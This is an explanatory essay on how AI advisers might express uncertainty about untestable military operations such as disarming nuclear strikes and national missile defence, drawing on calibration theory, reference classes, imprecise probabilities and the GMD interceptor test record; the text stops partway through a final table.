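# How AI advisers should state uncertainty about operations that can never be tested

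## Operations that can never be tested, and why AI is asked about them

Some military operations can never be tested before someone has to decide whether to carry them out. A leader considering a strike on an enemy's nuclear weapons cannot order a trial strike first, but can order studies, exercises and simulations. The leader can also consult an AI adviser, meaning an AI system, usually with a language model at its core, that gives assessments or estimates to a person who decides. Suppose the leader asks whether the strike will work, and the adviser answers that it has a 90% chance of success.

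The strike is an untestable operation, meaning that nobody can run it in full under realistic conditions beforehand to check whether it will succeed. Defence against a real missile attack is another example. A weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain tomorrow has thousands of earlier forecasts to look back on, but the 90% estimate for the strike has no such history. It may be based on component tests, a simulation and what the language model learned from books on strategy.

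The question of whether an operation will "work" is also vague, because "work" can mean that the weapons hit, that the enemy can no longer retaliate, or that the war ends on bearable terms. An estimate is of little use until somebody has settled which of these it is about. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast discussion, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms control official at the US National Security Council, complained about analysis that goes straight from "we can take out these targets" to the enemy's surrender. The host, Jordan Schneider, then imagined a computer that gives 97% certainty that a bomb dropped at a certain moment will kill a country's supreme leader. That estimate leaves open who takes over and whether there will be unrest.

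### What a disarming strike has to achieve

A disarming strike is an attack that aims to destroy a country's nuclear arsenal before the country can use it. Strategists call attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces "counterforce", and a disarming strike is the most ambitious kind. The American political scientists Lieber and Press (2016) write that by the mid-1960s neither superpower could have disarmed the other. There were too many targets, spread across too many kinds of launcher, and guidance was too inaccurate. Any attempt would have left the victim with many weapons to fire back.

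Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to fire back after absorbing an attack. This is why a disarming strike has so little margin for error. An air force wins if it destroys 95% of an enemy's tanks, but the same success rate against 100 nuclear weapons leaves five, each of which can wreck a city. North Korea's arsenal is far smaller than Russia's or China's, but the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, names Seoul, Tokyo and Washington as places that surviving weapons could hit.

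If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and failures are independent, which is a large assumption, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To get a 90% chance of leaving no survivors, the attacker needs about 99.9% against each target. A plan described as "99% effective" can therefore be more likely than not to fail. A planner might accept one or two survivors in the hope that a missile defence would stop them, but the plan would then depend on a second untested operation.

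In the 1960s an adviser could simply have answered no to the leader's question. The answer is now less clear. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. States relied on hardening (putting missiles in reinforced silos) and on concealment. More accurate weapons have made hardening less effective, and better remote sensing has made concealment less effective. In an abstract under the same title, Lieber cites "various models, methods, and evidence" as support. This support could hardly include a trial, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

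Experts disagree about how far concealment has weakened. On the ChinaTalk programme, Vaddi doubted that AI was close to making the oceans "transparent", so that an enemy could track missile submarines. Chris McGuire, who worked on the same issues at the State Department, thought it unsafe to bet on being able to hide a submarine even five or ten years from now. An AI adviser would have to take a position on this disagreement to produce an estimate for a disarming strike, even if its answer didn't state that position.

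### Four ways the evidence can be missing

The word "untestable" covers several different situations. Sometimes nobody has ever run the whole operation. Sometimes engineers have tried only the parts. A missile flies on one day and a radio link holds on another, but nobody has tested them together. Sometimes the whole operation has been tried, but under easier conditions, with a known schedule and no enemy trying to spoil it. And sometimes the result stays in dispute even after the operation has taken place.

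These situations are worth distinguishing because they weaken an estimate in different ways. Without a full run, there is no observed success rate. Tests of parts give rates for those parts, but combining them into an estimate for the whole operation relies on theory. Trials under easy conditions give a rate for the whole operation, but it is probably too high, by an amount nobody has measured. When the result is disputed, the estimate cannot be checked, even afterward.

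| | Has anyone run the whole? | Are there only tests of parts? | Are the trials easier than reality? | Could the result stay in dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming strike | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if weapons may have survived in hiding |
| National missile defence | Not against a real large attack | No, complete interceptions have taken place | Yes | Yes, at least over which shots hit |
| Commando raid with a mock-up | Nearly, in rehearsal | No | Somewhat | Seldom |
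| Warhead under a test ban | Only before the ban, when the design was new | Yes, since the ban | Yes, they stop short of a nuclear explosion | Hardly |

The disarming strike has all four gaps. Militaries test missiles and train crews, but no exercise includes a real enemy moving launchers and jamming signals. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, makes a related point about the attacker's own side. He writes that no current simulation can capture the whole American nuclear command system in a real crisis, and calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient".

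The result of a strike might also be unclear. Vaddi gave the example of a mobile missile launcher somewhere in a forest, with slightly outdated intelligence on its position. If the first weapon misses, or nobody can tell whether it hit, the attacker may have to use two or three. Accounts of the result also differed after a smaller, non-nuclear operation, the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. President Trump called the sites obliterated, while an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the setback in months.

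A national missile defence is better tested, since its crews shoot down targets in flight, though in few tests and under conditions that favour the defender. The United States fully tested its basic warhead designs, exploding more than a thousand nuclear devices between 1945 and 1992. Under a test ban, engineers have to use laboratory experiments and computer models to judge whether a warhead that has aged for decades, perhaps with some newly made parts, would still behave as the tested design did.

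A commando raid is a borderline case of an operation that can never be tested, because a team can build a copy of the target and practise the entire raid on it many times. But the copy can lack some of the real target's difficulties. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, American crews trained on a full-scale replica whose outer wall was partly chain-link fence. The real wall was solid and trapped the air that the rotors pushed down, so one helicopter lost lift and came down in the yard. The raid still succeeded. The handful of rehearsals had taught the planners a great deal, but had not shown them the effect of a solid wall.

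### What armed forces use language models for

People could now plausibly put such questions to an AI system. On May 1, 2026, the US War Department, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the purposes as streamlining data synthesis, improving situational understanding and supporting decisions in complex operations. The companies are approved for networks at "Impact Level 6", which handle secret data, and at "Impact Level 7", a label that Breaking Defense (2026) calls semi-official. At the time, some companies had contracts and others were still settling the details.

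Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), an overview of American military AI, describes two projects from the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy. "Agent Network" applies AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to campaign planning, battle management and decision support. "Ender's Foundry" concerns AI modelling and simulation. The overview also covers the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that brings together data for commanders and targeting staff. According to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, American forces used Maven across 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), in Military Strategy Magazine, notes that NATO declared its own version fully operational in August 2026 after tests across its operational headquarters.

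The models that Maven runs on change quickly. It ran on Anthropic's Claude until a dispute over limits on military use led the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September all the Maven work had moved to other models, and its users were comparing OpenAI's ChatGPT with xAI's Grok. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the move, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case. Avoiding that reliance is sensible purchasing, but what users had learned about when to trust the old model's estimates may not hold for the new one.

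Daily work with the department's AI falls somewhat short of the announcements. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to...*, reports that GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI platform, had 1.3 million users within five months, and that the addition of ChatGPT and Grok gave 3 million military and civilian workers access to those models. The War Department counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. Yet one official told Vincent that it was impossible to build agents there, that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes with a commercial model at home, and that the department should "not oversell" its progress. The complaint was about GenAI.mil, so it is weak evidence about the classified tools.

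### Where nuclear planning could draw on them

Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to general planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Shanahan, writing in September 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use.

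The United States stated in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a shorter statement about human control. These promises leave the decision to a person, but that person can still read an AI system's estimate first, and there are good reasons why they might want one.

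Vaddi said the picture in a nuclear war would be "pretty fuzzy", since one warhead's explosion may disable another, and a target may already be gone because something next to it was hit. An AI system, according to Vaddi, could keep track of this faster than a staff, recommend options, and point out targets that no longer matter or no longer exist. Adm. Richard Correll heads US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the American nuclear arsenal. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes him on decision-support and wargaming tools that can "quickly model missions" for leaders. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. AI is also likely to be used in early warning. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) expects that AI could improve how warning systems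 process, verify and present information on possible missile launches.

An AI system can also influence a nuclear plan without any formal role in it. American doctrine lists planning, which means writing and revising plans for using the weapons, as one of the five functions of nuclear command. Shanahan worries that an analyst might use a language model for an ordinary task, such as scoping a problem, and that the output might end up in a broader assessment that nuclear planners later use, with no note of where it came from. He therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which seems a modest request. A leader who doesn't know that a number came from a language model can't ask how accurate that model's numbers usually are.

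Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, argues that the main danger is overconfidence, because in a crisis AI could persuade leaders that an enemy's forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are. This is a forecast, and AI could also have the opposite effect. An adviser that showed a leader that a 99% chance of success against each target meant a 37% chance against all of them might talk the leader out of a strike. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on whether the adviser's probabilities deserve to be believed.

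### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

A probability for an event that will happen at most once has to express a degree of belief, not a count of past successes. The degree of belief is how strongly the available evidence supports expecting the event. For example, someone who is 90% confident that the strike will succeed should be willing to pay up to 90 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it does.

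An adviser is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If it makes 100 claims at 80%, about 80 of them should come true. If only 60 do, the adviser is overconfident at that level. But calibration alone doesn't make an adviser useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

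Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, which turn each probability and its outcome into a number. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

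The square matters. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what it believes, and the Brier score has this property. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster believes and *q* the one it reports. The score it should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. If the error were not squared, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, so exaggerating would give a better expected score.

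None of this can be calculated without an outcome. An AI adviser can answer thousands of questions about elections, shipping or the weather, and receive a score on each once the true answer is known. These are called resolved questions. The leader's question about the strike has no outcome when the leader needs the answer, and it will never have one if the strike doesn't take place. There are also few similar cases. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) points out that AI systems have little data from nuclear crises to learn from, and that a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

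## What calibration means for an event that happens once or never

Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a single forecast can't be well or badly calibrated by itself. Before the 2011 raid in Pakistan, American officials could not be sure that Osama bin Laden was in the compound. Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) quotes President Obama's description of the odds as "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was there, so a forecast of 55% has a Brier score of about 0.20, and an aide who had said 95% would have done better, with a score of 0.0025. But one outcome can't show whether the aide's 95% claims come true 95% of the time, or whether 55% was the wrong number for the evidence Obama had.

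Anyone who calls the adviser's 90% for the strike "well calibrated" must therefore be talking about the adviser and its other forecasts.

### What a calibrated forecaster gets right

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives a formal account of calibration. In it, a forecaster states a probability each day for an event on the next day, such as rain in Denver, and learns what happened before making the next forecast. A critic tests the forecaster on some of the days, chosen by almost any rule, such as all the days when the forecast was close to 30%, or all the Tuesdays that followed two wet days. The only restriction is that the critic must decide whether to include a day before seeing its outcome, since otherwise the critic could choose only the dry ones.

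After *k* days, let *p*ₖ be the share of the chosen days on which it rained, and let *π*ₖ be the average forecast for those days. The forecaster passes the test if

*p*ₖ − *π*ₖ → 0

as the number of chosen days grows without limit.

This definition compares forecasts with outcomes, without referring to a "true" probability of rain. It also doesn't require the days to be alike, so an AI adviser's forecasts about elections, shipping and the weather can go into one record. This is useful because nobody has a long series of identical military operations.

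Dawid then proved that a coherent forecaster that learns every outcome must be certain, by its own probabilities, that it will pass every test of this kind. A forecaster is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose. The theorem concerns only the forecaster's expectations, so it doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will match the weather. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that someone who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day, and sure of none on even-numbered days, is coherent. Oakes (1985) constructed a climate in which any coherent forecaster fails these tests, because it rains on 80% of the days to which the forecaster gives 30%, and on 20% of the days to which it gives 80%.

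So an adviser's assurance that its probabilities are well calibrated is very weak evidence that they are. Dawid was uneasy about the theorem for a related reason, which is that a coherent forecaster has to rule out its own miscalibration however bad its record becomes. He thought people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as a statistical program, which users modify or drop when its predictions clash with events. Users can check an AI adviser's election forecasts against results in this way, but they can't check its estimates for strikes that never take place.

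The theorem also requires the daily feedback. Suppose an adviser gives each of a hundred raids a 90% chance of success, but all the raids rely on one informer and the adviser learns no results until the end. Nearly all the raids will succeed if the informer is honest and fail otherwise. The 90% may be a reasonable estimate for each raid, but the adviser shouldn't expect the number of successes to be close to 90.

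A good overall record can hide a bad part. Suppose an adviser has made 1,000 claims at 90% confidence, and 900 have come true. Of the 950 claims about civilian matters, 880 (93%) came true, but of the 50 about military operations, only 20 (40%) did. The adviser is perfectly calibrated over the whole record, yet a general who relied on its military claims would be wrong more often than right. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid therefore sets a stricter standard, under which a forecaster has to be calibrated on every subset that a critic could pick out using the forecaster's own information.

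### The same strike in three reference classes

Someone has to decide which subset of past cases, or reference class, the strike belongs to, then take a frequency from that class and apply it to the strike. Suppose the leader is considering a surprise air attack, outside open war, on a small nuclear arsenal that the enemy keeps on mobile launchers. Three analysts look for precedents.

| Reference class | Cases | Successes |
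|---|---|---|
| Air raids, outside open war, on another state's nuclear programme, before 2025 | Israel on Iraq (1981) and on Syria (2007) | 2 of 2 |
| Surprise air attacks at the start of a war, meant to destroy an enemy's striking force on the ground | Germany on the Soviet Union (1941), Israel on Egypt (1967), Pakistan on India (1971), Iraq on Iran (1980) | 2 of 4 |
| Air attacks on mobile missile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War | About 80 launchers that aircrews reported destroying | None confirmed |

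The frequencies are 100%, 50% and 0%, and each class resembles the planned strike in an important way. The analysts could also have drawn the classes differently. Adding Japan's attack on American aircraft in the Philippines in 1941 changes 2 of 4 to 3 of 5. Israel reported much better results against Iranian launchers in June 2025, so a later starting date would change the last row. Even the successful attacks on air forces left some aircraft intact, whereas a disarming strike must not leave any nuclear weapons intact.

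Counting only cases with terrain, intelligence and weapons similar to the strike's doesn't solve the problem. Dawid explains why with the example of Sam, who wants to know the risk of dying in the next year. An insurer can match Sam to people of the same age, then to those with the same smoking habits, diet and so on. Each added detail makes the group more like Sam but also smaller, until it contains only Sam. There's little evidence that the frequency of death settles to a stable value along the way. The leader's analysts have only two or four cases to begin with, so they would run out of precedents almost at once.

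This is the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects nearly every account of probability, not just those that define probability as a frequency. An adviser who uses 90% to express a degree of belief still needs a reason to give some past cases more weight than others. A language model can produce the number without listing those cases, so the leader may not learn whether 1981 or 1991 influenced it more.

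AI can help with the reference class problem when a system makes predictions about many individuals at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper, argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across the whole set of predictions, but can't solve it for an individual case. This helps a hospital or an insurer, but it doesn't solve the problem for a leader deciding on a single strike.

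### Carrying trust over from resolved questions

Without a suitable record of strikes, the best argument for trusting the adviser relies on its record elsewhere. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The adviser is well calibrated on resolved questions.
2. The same process produced its answer about the strike.
3. The strike question does not differ from the resolved ones in a way that breaks this process.
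4. So the leader should trust the 90% about as much as the adviser's other 90% claims.

People reason this way whenever they trust an experienced doctor with an unusual patient, and the form of the argument is reasonable.

Researchers can check the adviser's calibration on resolved questions, at least for moderate probabilities. Very high probabilities, such as the 99.9% per target that a disarming strike may need, are harder to check. If an adviser's 99.9% claims come true only 99% of the time, its failure rate is ten times the stated one, but it still has a 37% chance of getting 100 of them right in a row.

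The answer about the strike may not have come from the same process, even if the software is identical. The adviser may draw on polls, betting markets and other forecasters' published views for an election, but for the strike it may have a simulation, some classified reports and a plan written by officers who want the leader to approve it. The model may also be different, as users of Maven found in 2026.

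The third premise is the weakest, partly because the enemy in a strike can react. A launcher crew that suspects the attacker can see one valley will drive to another, whereas a forecast doesn't change where rain falls. Oakes's climate, in which the weather depends on the forecast, was a mathematical device, but a well-informed enemy could have a somewhat similar effect by preparing most carefully where the attacker was most confident.

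Another reason is that the adviser's record contains only questions that somebody could eventually answer. It is often clear in advance which questions will never resolve, so a critic using Dawid's rules could pick them out, but would have no outcomes to compare with the forecasts. A long record doesn't fix this. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* makes the related point that no finite amount of data can verify that a probability holds up under every way of dividing the cases.

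The best reply is that every new question differs from the old ones in some way, yet people can usually still learn from a record. If an adviser has stayed calibrated on wars, epidemics and court cases that its developers never tuned it for, it has some general ability to recognise thin evidence and lower its probabilities. Some parts of the strike question can also be tested without a strike. For example, an adviser can predict where a launcher will be tomorrow, and satellite images can show whether it was right. The leader's human staff would also have to extrapolate from other questions to this one, and few staffs have ever scored their past forecasts.

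This reply justifies giving the adviser's number some weight, but not full weight. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 70% chance that the adviser's calibration carries over to the strike. If it does, the strike has a 90% chance of success. If it doesn't, the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, for all the leader knows. The overall probability of success is then between 63% (0.7 × 0.9) and 93% (0.63 + 0.3). Philosophers disagree about how the leader should act on a range like this.

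### One number, a range or no number

Suppose that, compared with not striking, a failed strike would be four times as bad for this leader as a successful one would be good. The strike is then worth its risk only if the probability of success is above 80%.

A strict Bayesian holds that a rational person always has a single probability for any claim and revises it as evidence comes in. The main reason is that people have to act. The leader will either order the strike or not, and ordering it makes sense only for someone who puts the probability above 80%. It doesn't matter to the Bayesian that the strike happens only once. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing*, a 2004 paper, argues that every probability concerns a single case when somebody uses it. For example, a patient who chooses a treatment because it works for most people is using that fact to judge whether it will work for them.

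The Bayesian still has to fill in a probability for the part the leader has no idea about. The usual choice is 50%, which gives 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%, and the Bayesian advises against the strike. Filling in 70% would have given 84% and the opposite advice, so the decision depends on an assumption that no evidence supports.

This is the main complaint of philosophers who prefer imprecise probabilities, which are sets of probabilities, usually described as ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), by Seamus Bradley, compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion that fits the evidence. James Joyce, a leading defender of the approach, illustrates the need for it with two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. The other has never been tossed and may be heavily biased. A strict Bayesian gives heads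 50% for both. Joyce would give 50% for the first coin and the range from 0 to 100% for the second, because the evidence about the second coin doesn't rule out any probability.

Ranges can also come from precise estimates. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the strike destroys all the missiles in silos and a 90% chance that it destroys all those on launchers, but nobody knows how the two outcomes are related. The chance of both is then between 80% and 90%. A single figure such as 81%, which assumes independence, goes beyond the evidence.

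A defender of ranges would give the leader a range of 63% to 93% for the strike. Because that range includes 80%, the evidence doesn't settle whether to strike, and the leader needs another rule for choosing. One cautious rule is to act on the lowest figure, which again means no strike.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) argues that no such rule is acceptable. Someone might give rain a probability ranging from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers this person two bets, one immediately after the other, and announces both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. But Bet A is attractive only if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B only if it is above 40%. The person's range includes values above and below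 each threshold, so each bet seems optional, and the person may refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. The person could always bet using the midpoint of the range, here 45%, but this brings back the single number that the range was meant to avoid. The person could instead resolve to take Bet B after refusing Bet A. But Bet B has the same payoffs whether or not anyone offered Bet A first, so Elga sees no reason for someone who cares only about money to treat it differently.

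Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Other critics found a decision rule for ranges that does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that trouble in making decisions would not, by itself, make ranges a bad description of belief. This last point matters most for an AI adviser, whose job is to describe the evidence to the person who decides. The adviser can report a range and leave the leader to choose a rule for acting on it.

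Ranges have other drawbacks. An adviser that expresses complete ignorance as a range of 0 to 100% can't learn from ordinary evidence. Suppose a test result is nine times as likely if the strike would work as if it wouldn't. A starting range of 10% to 90% then rises to between 50% and about 99%, but a range of 0 to 100% doesn't change. Ranges are also hard to score. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem that imprecise probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that always makes the honest range the single best report. Developers therefore can't use such a rule to train an adviser to give ranges, though they can use one for single numbers.

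In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds to what he called the weight of the argument, roughly the amount of relevant evidence behind it. A range tends to mix probability and weight together. The two coins have the same probability of heads but very different weight. An adviser could tell the leader 78% and add that this figure rests on little evidence, so another month of surveillance might change it a lot. Intelligence agencies make a similar distinction when they report likelihood and confidence on different scales. Bayesians can accept the distinction too, since new evidence has less effect on a probability that already rests on a lot of evidence. The width of a range is a less reliable sign of weight, because two good witnesses who contradict each other can produce a wide range even when the leader has plenty of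 evidence.

Keynes also thought that some questions have no numerical answer. He wrote of matters such as the price of copper in twenty years that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". In 1921, the economist Frank Knight had similarly distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Elga's examples of questions with unspecific evidence include whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century. An adviser who followed Knight would refuse to give the leader a probability for the strike, and would instead list the ways it could fail and ask whether the leader could live with each of them.

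This refusal is honest, but the leader can't use it to compare the strike with a blockade or with doing nothing, and nobody can ever score it for accuracy. Keynes conceded that people who have to act will behave as if they had done the calculation. The range seems the best of these answers for a leader, provided the adviser also explains where it came from. From "63% to 93%", the leader can see that the decision depends on something nobody knows. The leader couldn't see this from "78%" alone, and wouldn't learn of the 63% lower bound if the adviser gave no number.

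### Strikes that nobody carries out

If the leader decides against the strike, the adviser's 90% becomes a claim about what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Before the decision, the number could work as the price of a conditional bet that pays if the strike goes ahead and succeeds, loses if it goes ahead and fails, and is refunded if it never takes place. The estimate for a cancelled strike therefore has a clear meaning, but there is no outcome to check it against.

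Operations that go ahead are a poor guide to the cancelled ones, because leaders often know things that the adviser doesn't, such as a commander's private doubts. Among operations that an adviser gives a 90% chance of success, the ones that leaders approve might succeed 95% of the time, while the ones they cancel would have succeeded only 70% of the time. A record of approved operations would make the adviser look slightly too cautious and would hide that it was badly overconfident about the cancelled ones.

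It is unclear what would make it true that a cancelled strike would have succeeded. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known account around 1970. On this account, the strike would have succeeded if it succeeds in all the possible situations that are most like the real one except that the leader gives the order. But a gust of wind, or a driver who parks a launcher under a different bridge, could change the outcome, so the strike probably succeeds in some of these situations and fails in others. Lewis then counts both "it would have succeeded" and "it would have failed" as false, while Stalnaker counts neither as definitely true or false.

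The 90% could still describe a physical chance that depended on where the launchers were, how reliable the weapons were and how well the crews had trained. The adviser's number would then be right or wrong, but nobody could observe which. Some people explain such a chance as how often the operation would succeed if history were rerun many times. Dawid finds this "closer to science fiction than to real science", though he allows that the picture can help people grasp a number. He treats the probability of a single event as always relative to some body of information. On this view, the 90% is a claim about how strongly the adviser's evidence supported success, and a reviewer can criticise it for ignoring evidence or reasoning badly, whether or not the operation would have succeeded.

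Later discoveries can also count against the estimate. In October 1962, President Kennedy considered an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Gen. Maxwell Taylor told him that the military could destroy at best 90% of the known missiles, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Thirty years later, the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov disclosed that Soviet forces on the island also had short-range nuclear weapons. If an adviser had given a 90% chance that a strike on the known missiles would leave no usable nuclear weapons in Cuba, the adviser would almost certainly have been wrong. Historians can establish this even though the strike never happened.

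Historians would find it much harder to show that a cancelled strike would have worked than that it would have failed. One undiscovered launcher is enough to show that a disarming strike would have fallen short, but to show that it would have succeeded, they would have to know how every weapon would have performed. Researchers who scored an adviser on cancelled operations from the archives would therefore find more clear failures than clear successes, and the adviser would look more overconfident than it was.

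## What a handful of partial tests can show

Missile defence has more of a test record than a disarming strike. Since 1999 the United States has tried 20 times to hit a target with Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), its only system for protecting the whole country against intercontinental missiles. GMD has 44 interceptors in silos in Alaska and California. Each is a rocket carrying a kill vehicle, a device that destroys an incoming warhead in space by steering into it. If a leader asks about GMD's chances against a North Korean missile, an AI adviser can count the hits and misses in these tests, but people who have looked at them have arrived at success rates from about half to 100%.

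### Three tests or twenty

A film made the disagreement public. In *A House of Dynamite* (2025), two interceptors fail to stop a single missile heading for Chicago, and the secretary of defense is furious that a $50 billion system has only coin-toss odds of working. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the Missile Defense Agency, which develops GMD, wrote an internal memo about the film on October 16, 2025, so that its leaders would not be "surprised" by the topic. Agency officials credited the current interceptors with "a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade".

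Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a longtime critic of the system, replied in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (2025) that only three tests had taken place in the last decade, and that about half of the 20 tests over 25 years had failed. Markey (2025), a US senator, then wrote to the Pentagon asking what data supported the 100% figure and how the tests resembled and differed from a real attack.

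Both sides can cite real tests. The dates below come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021), except the date of the last test, which comes from the agency's notice *FTG-12 (Flight Test Ground-Based Midcourse Defense-12)* (2023).

| Period | Hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2002 | Oct 2, 1999; July 14, 2001; Dec 3, 2001; Mar 15, 2002; Oct 14, 2002 | Jan 19, 2000; July 8, 2000; Dec 11, 2002 |
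| 2004 to 2013 | Sept 1, 2006; Sept 28, 2007; Dec 5, 2008 | Dec 15, 2004; Feb 14, 2005; Jan 31, 2010; Dec 15, 2010; July 5, 2013 |
| 2014 to 2023 | June 22, 2014; May 30, 2017; Mar 25, 2019; Dec 11, 2023 | None |

That makes 12 hits in 20 tests, or 60%. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study that Grego helped to lead, gives 11 in 20. The difference is probably due to the September 2006 test. The agency scores it as a hit, but the Pentagon's independent test office scored it "no kill" because the kill vehicle struck the target only a glancing blow and did not destroy it. Neither count includes a May 2007 test in which the target malfunctioned and the crew never launched an interceptor.

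The total in the agency's 2021 record is also wrong, since it gives 12 successes in 19 attempts but the table below it lists 11 hits and 8 misses. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2019) gave 10 in 18, and only one test took place between the two records. In that test, according to Janes, the crew fired two interceptors at a single target. The first destroyed the warhead and the second struck a piece of the debris, so the agency seems to have added two successes but only one attempt. An AI adviser that copied the published total would report a 63% success rate, although the table supports only 58%.

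The agency defends its 100% figure by arguing that the interceptors that missed were older designs. This is reasonable up to a point, because a fault that no longer exists shouldn't keep counting against an interceptor. The tests up to 2002 used prototypes, and engineers looked for the cause of each later failure and tried to fix it.

But the prototypes hit in 5 of 8 tests, while the interceptors that followed them hit in only 3 of 8 up to July 2013. Some older designs are also still in use. The American Physical Society describes three types of kill vehicle in the current force, each with a different success rate in tests. The oldest type missed in July 2013, and the type that hit in June 2014 had missed twice in 2010. Some faults have also recurred in later hardware. Kill vehicles failed to separate from their boosters in July 2000, December 2002 and July 2013, so a failure in a prototype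 did provide some evidence about interceptors built years later.

The choice of starting date is harder to defend. Any record that ends with a success is perfect if the count begins after the last failure. GMD also had four hits in a row by October 2002, then failed three times running. In 2003, between the first and second of those failures, the Pentagon's acquisition chief predicted that "effectiveness is in the 90 percent range". Counting only intercept attempts also leaves out a January 2016 flight that was meant to pass close to its target. The Los Angeles Times reported that a thruster stopped working and the kill vehicle passed 20 times farther away than planned.

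The agency's rule against counting tests of older designs would also leave its next interceptor with no intercept record. Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that Lockheed Martin's replacement interceptor was still awaiting a design review in August 2026, after an 18-month delay over motor problems. An adviser would do better to count the old tests at a reduced weight and tell the leader what weight it chose.

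### How much a perfect record proves

Three hits in a row can easily happen by luck. If interceptors hit half the time, three tests will all succeed one time in eight. More generally, if the true hit rate is *p* and the tests are independent, *n* tests will all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. Statisticians ask how low *p* could be before a perfect result became too unlikely to take seriously, and they usually draw the line at 5%. For three tests this gives

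*p*³ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37

At 95% confidence, three hits in three tests rule out only hit rates below 37%. The 95% means that someone who sets lower limits this way for many systems will set them too high at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the true rate is above 37%, which would also depend on what someone believed before the tests.

The same calculation, in a form that allows for misses, can be applied to each way of counting the GMD tests.

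| Tests counted | Hits | Observed rate | Lowest true rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decade before the memo | 3 of 3 | 100% | 37% |
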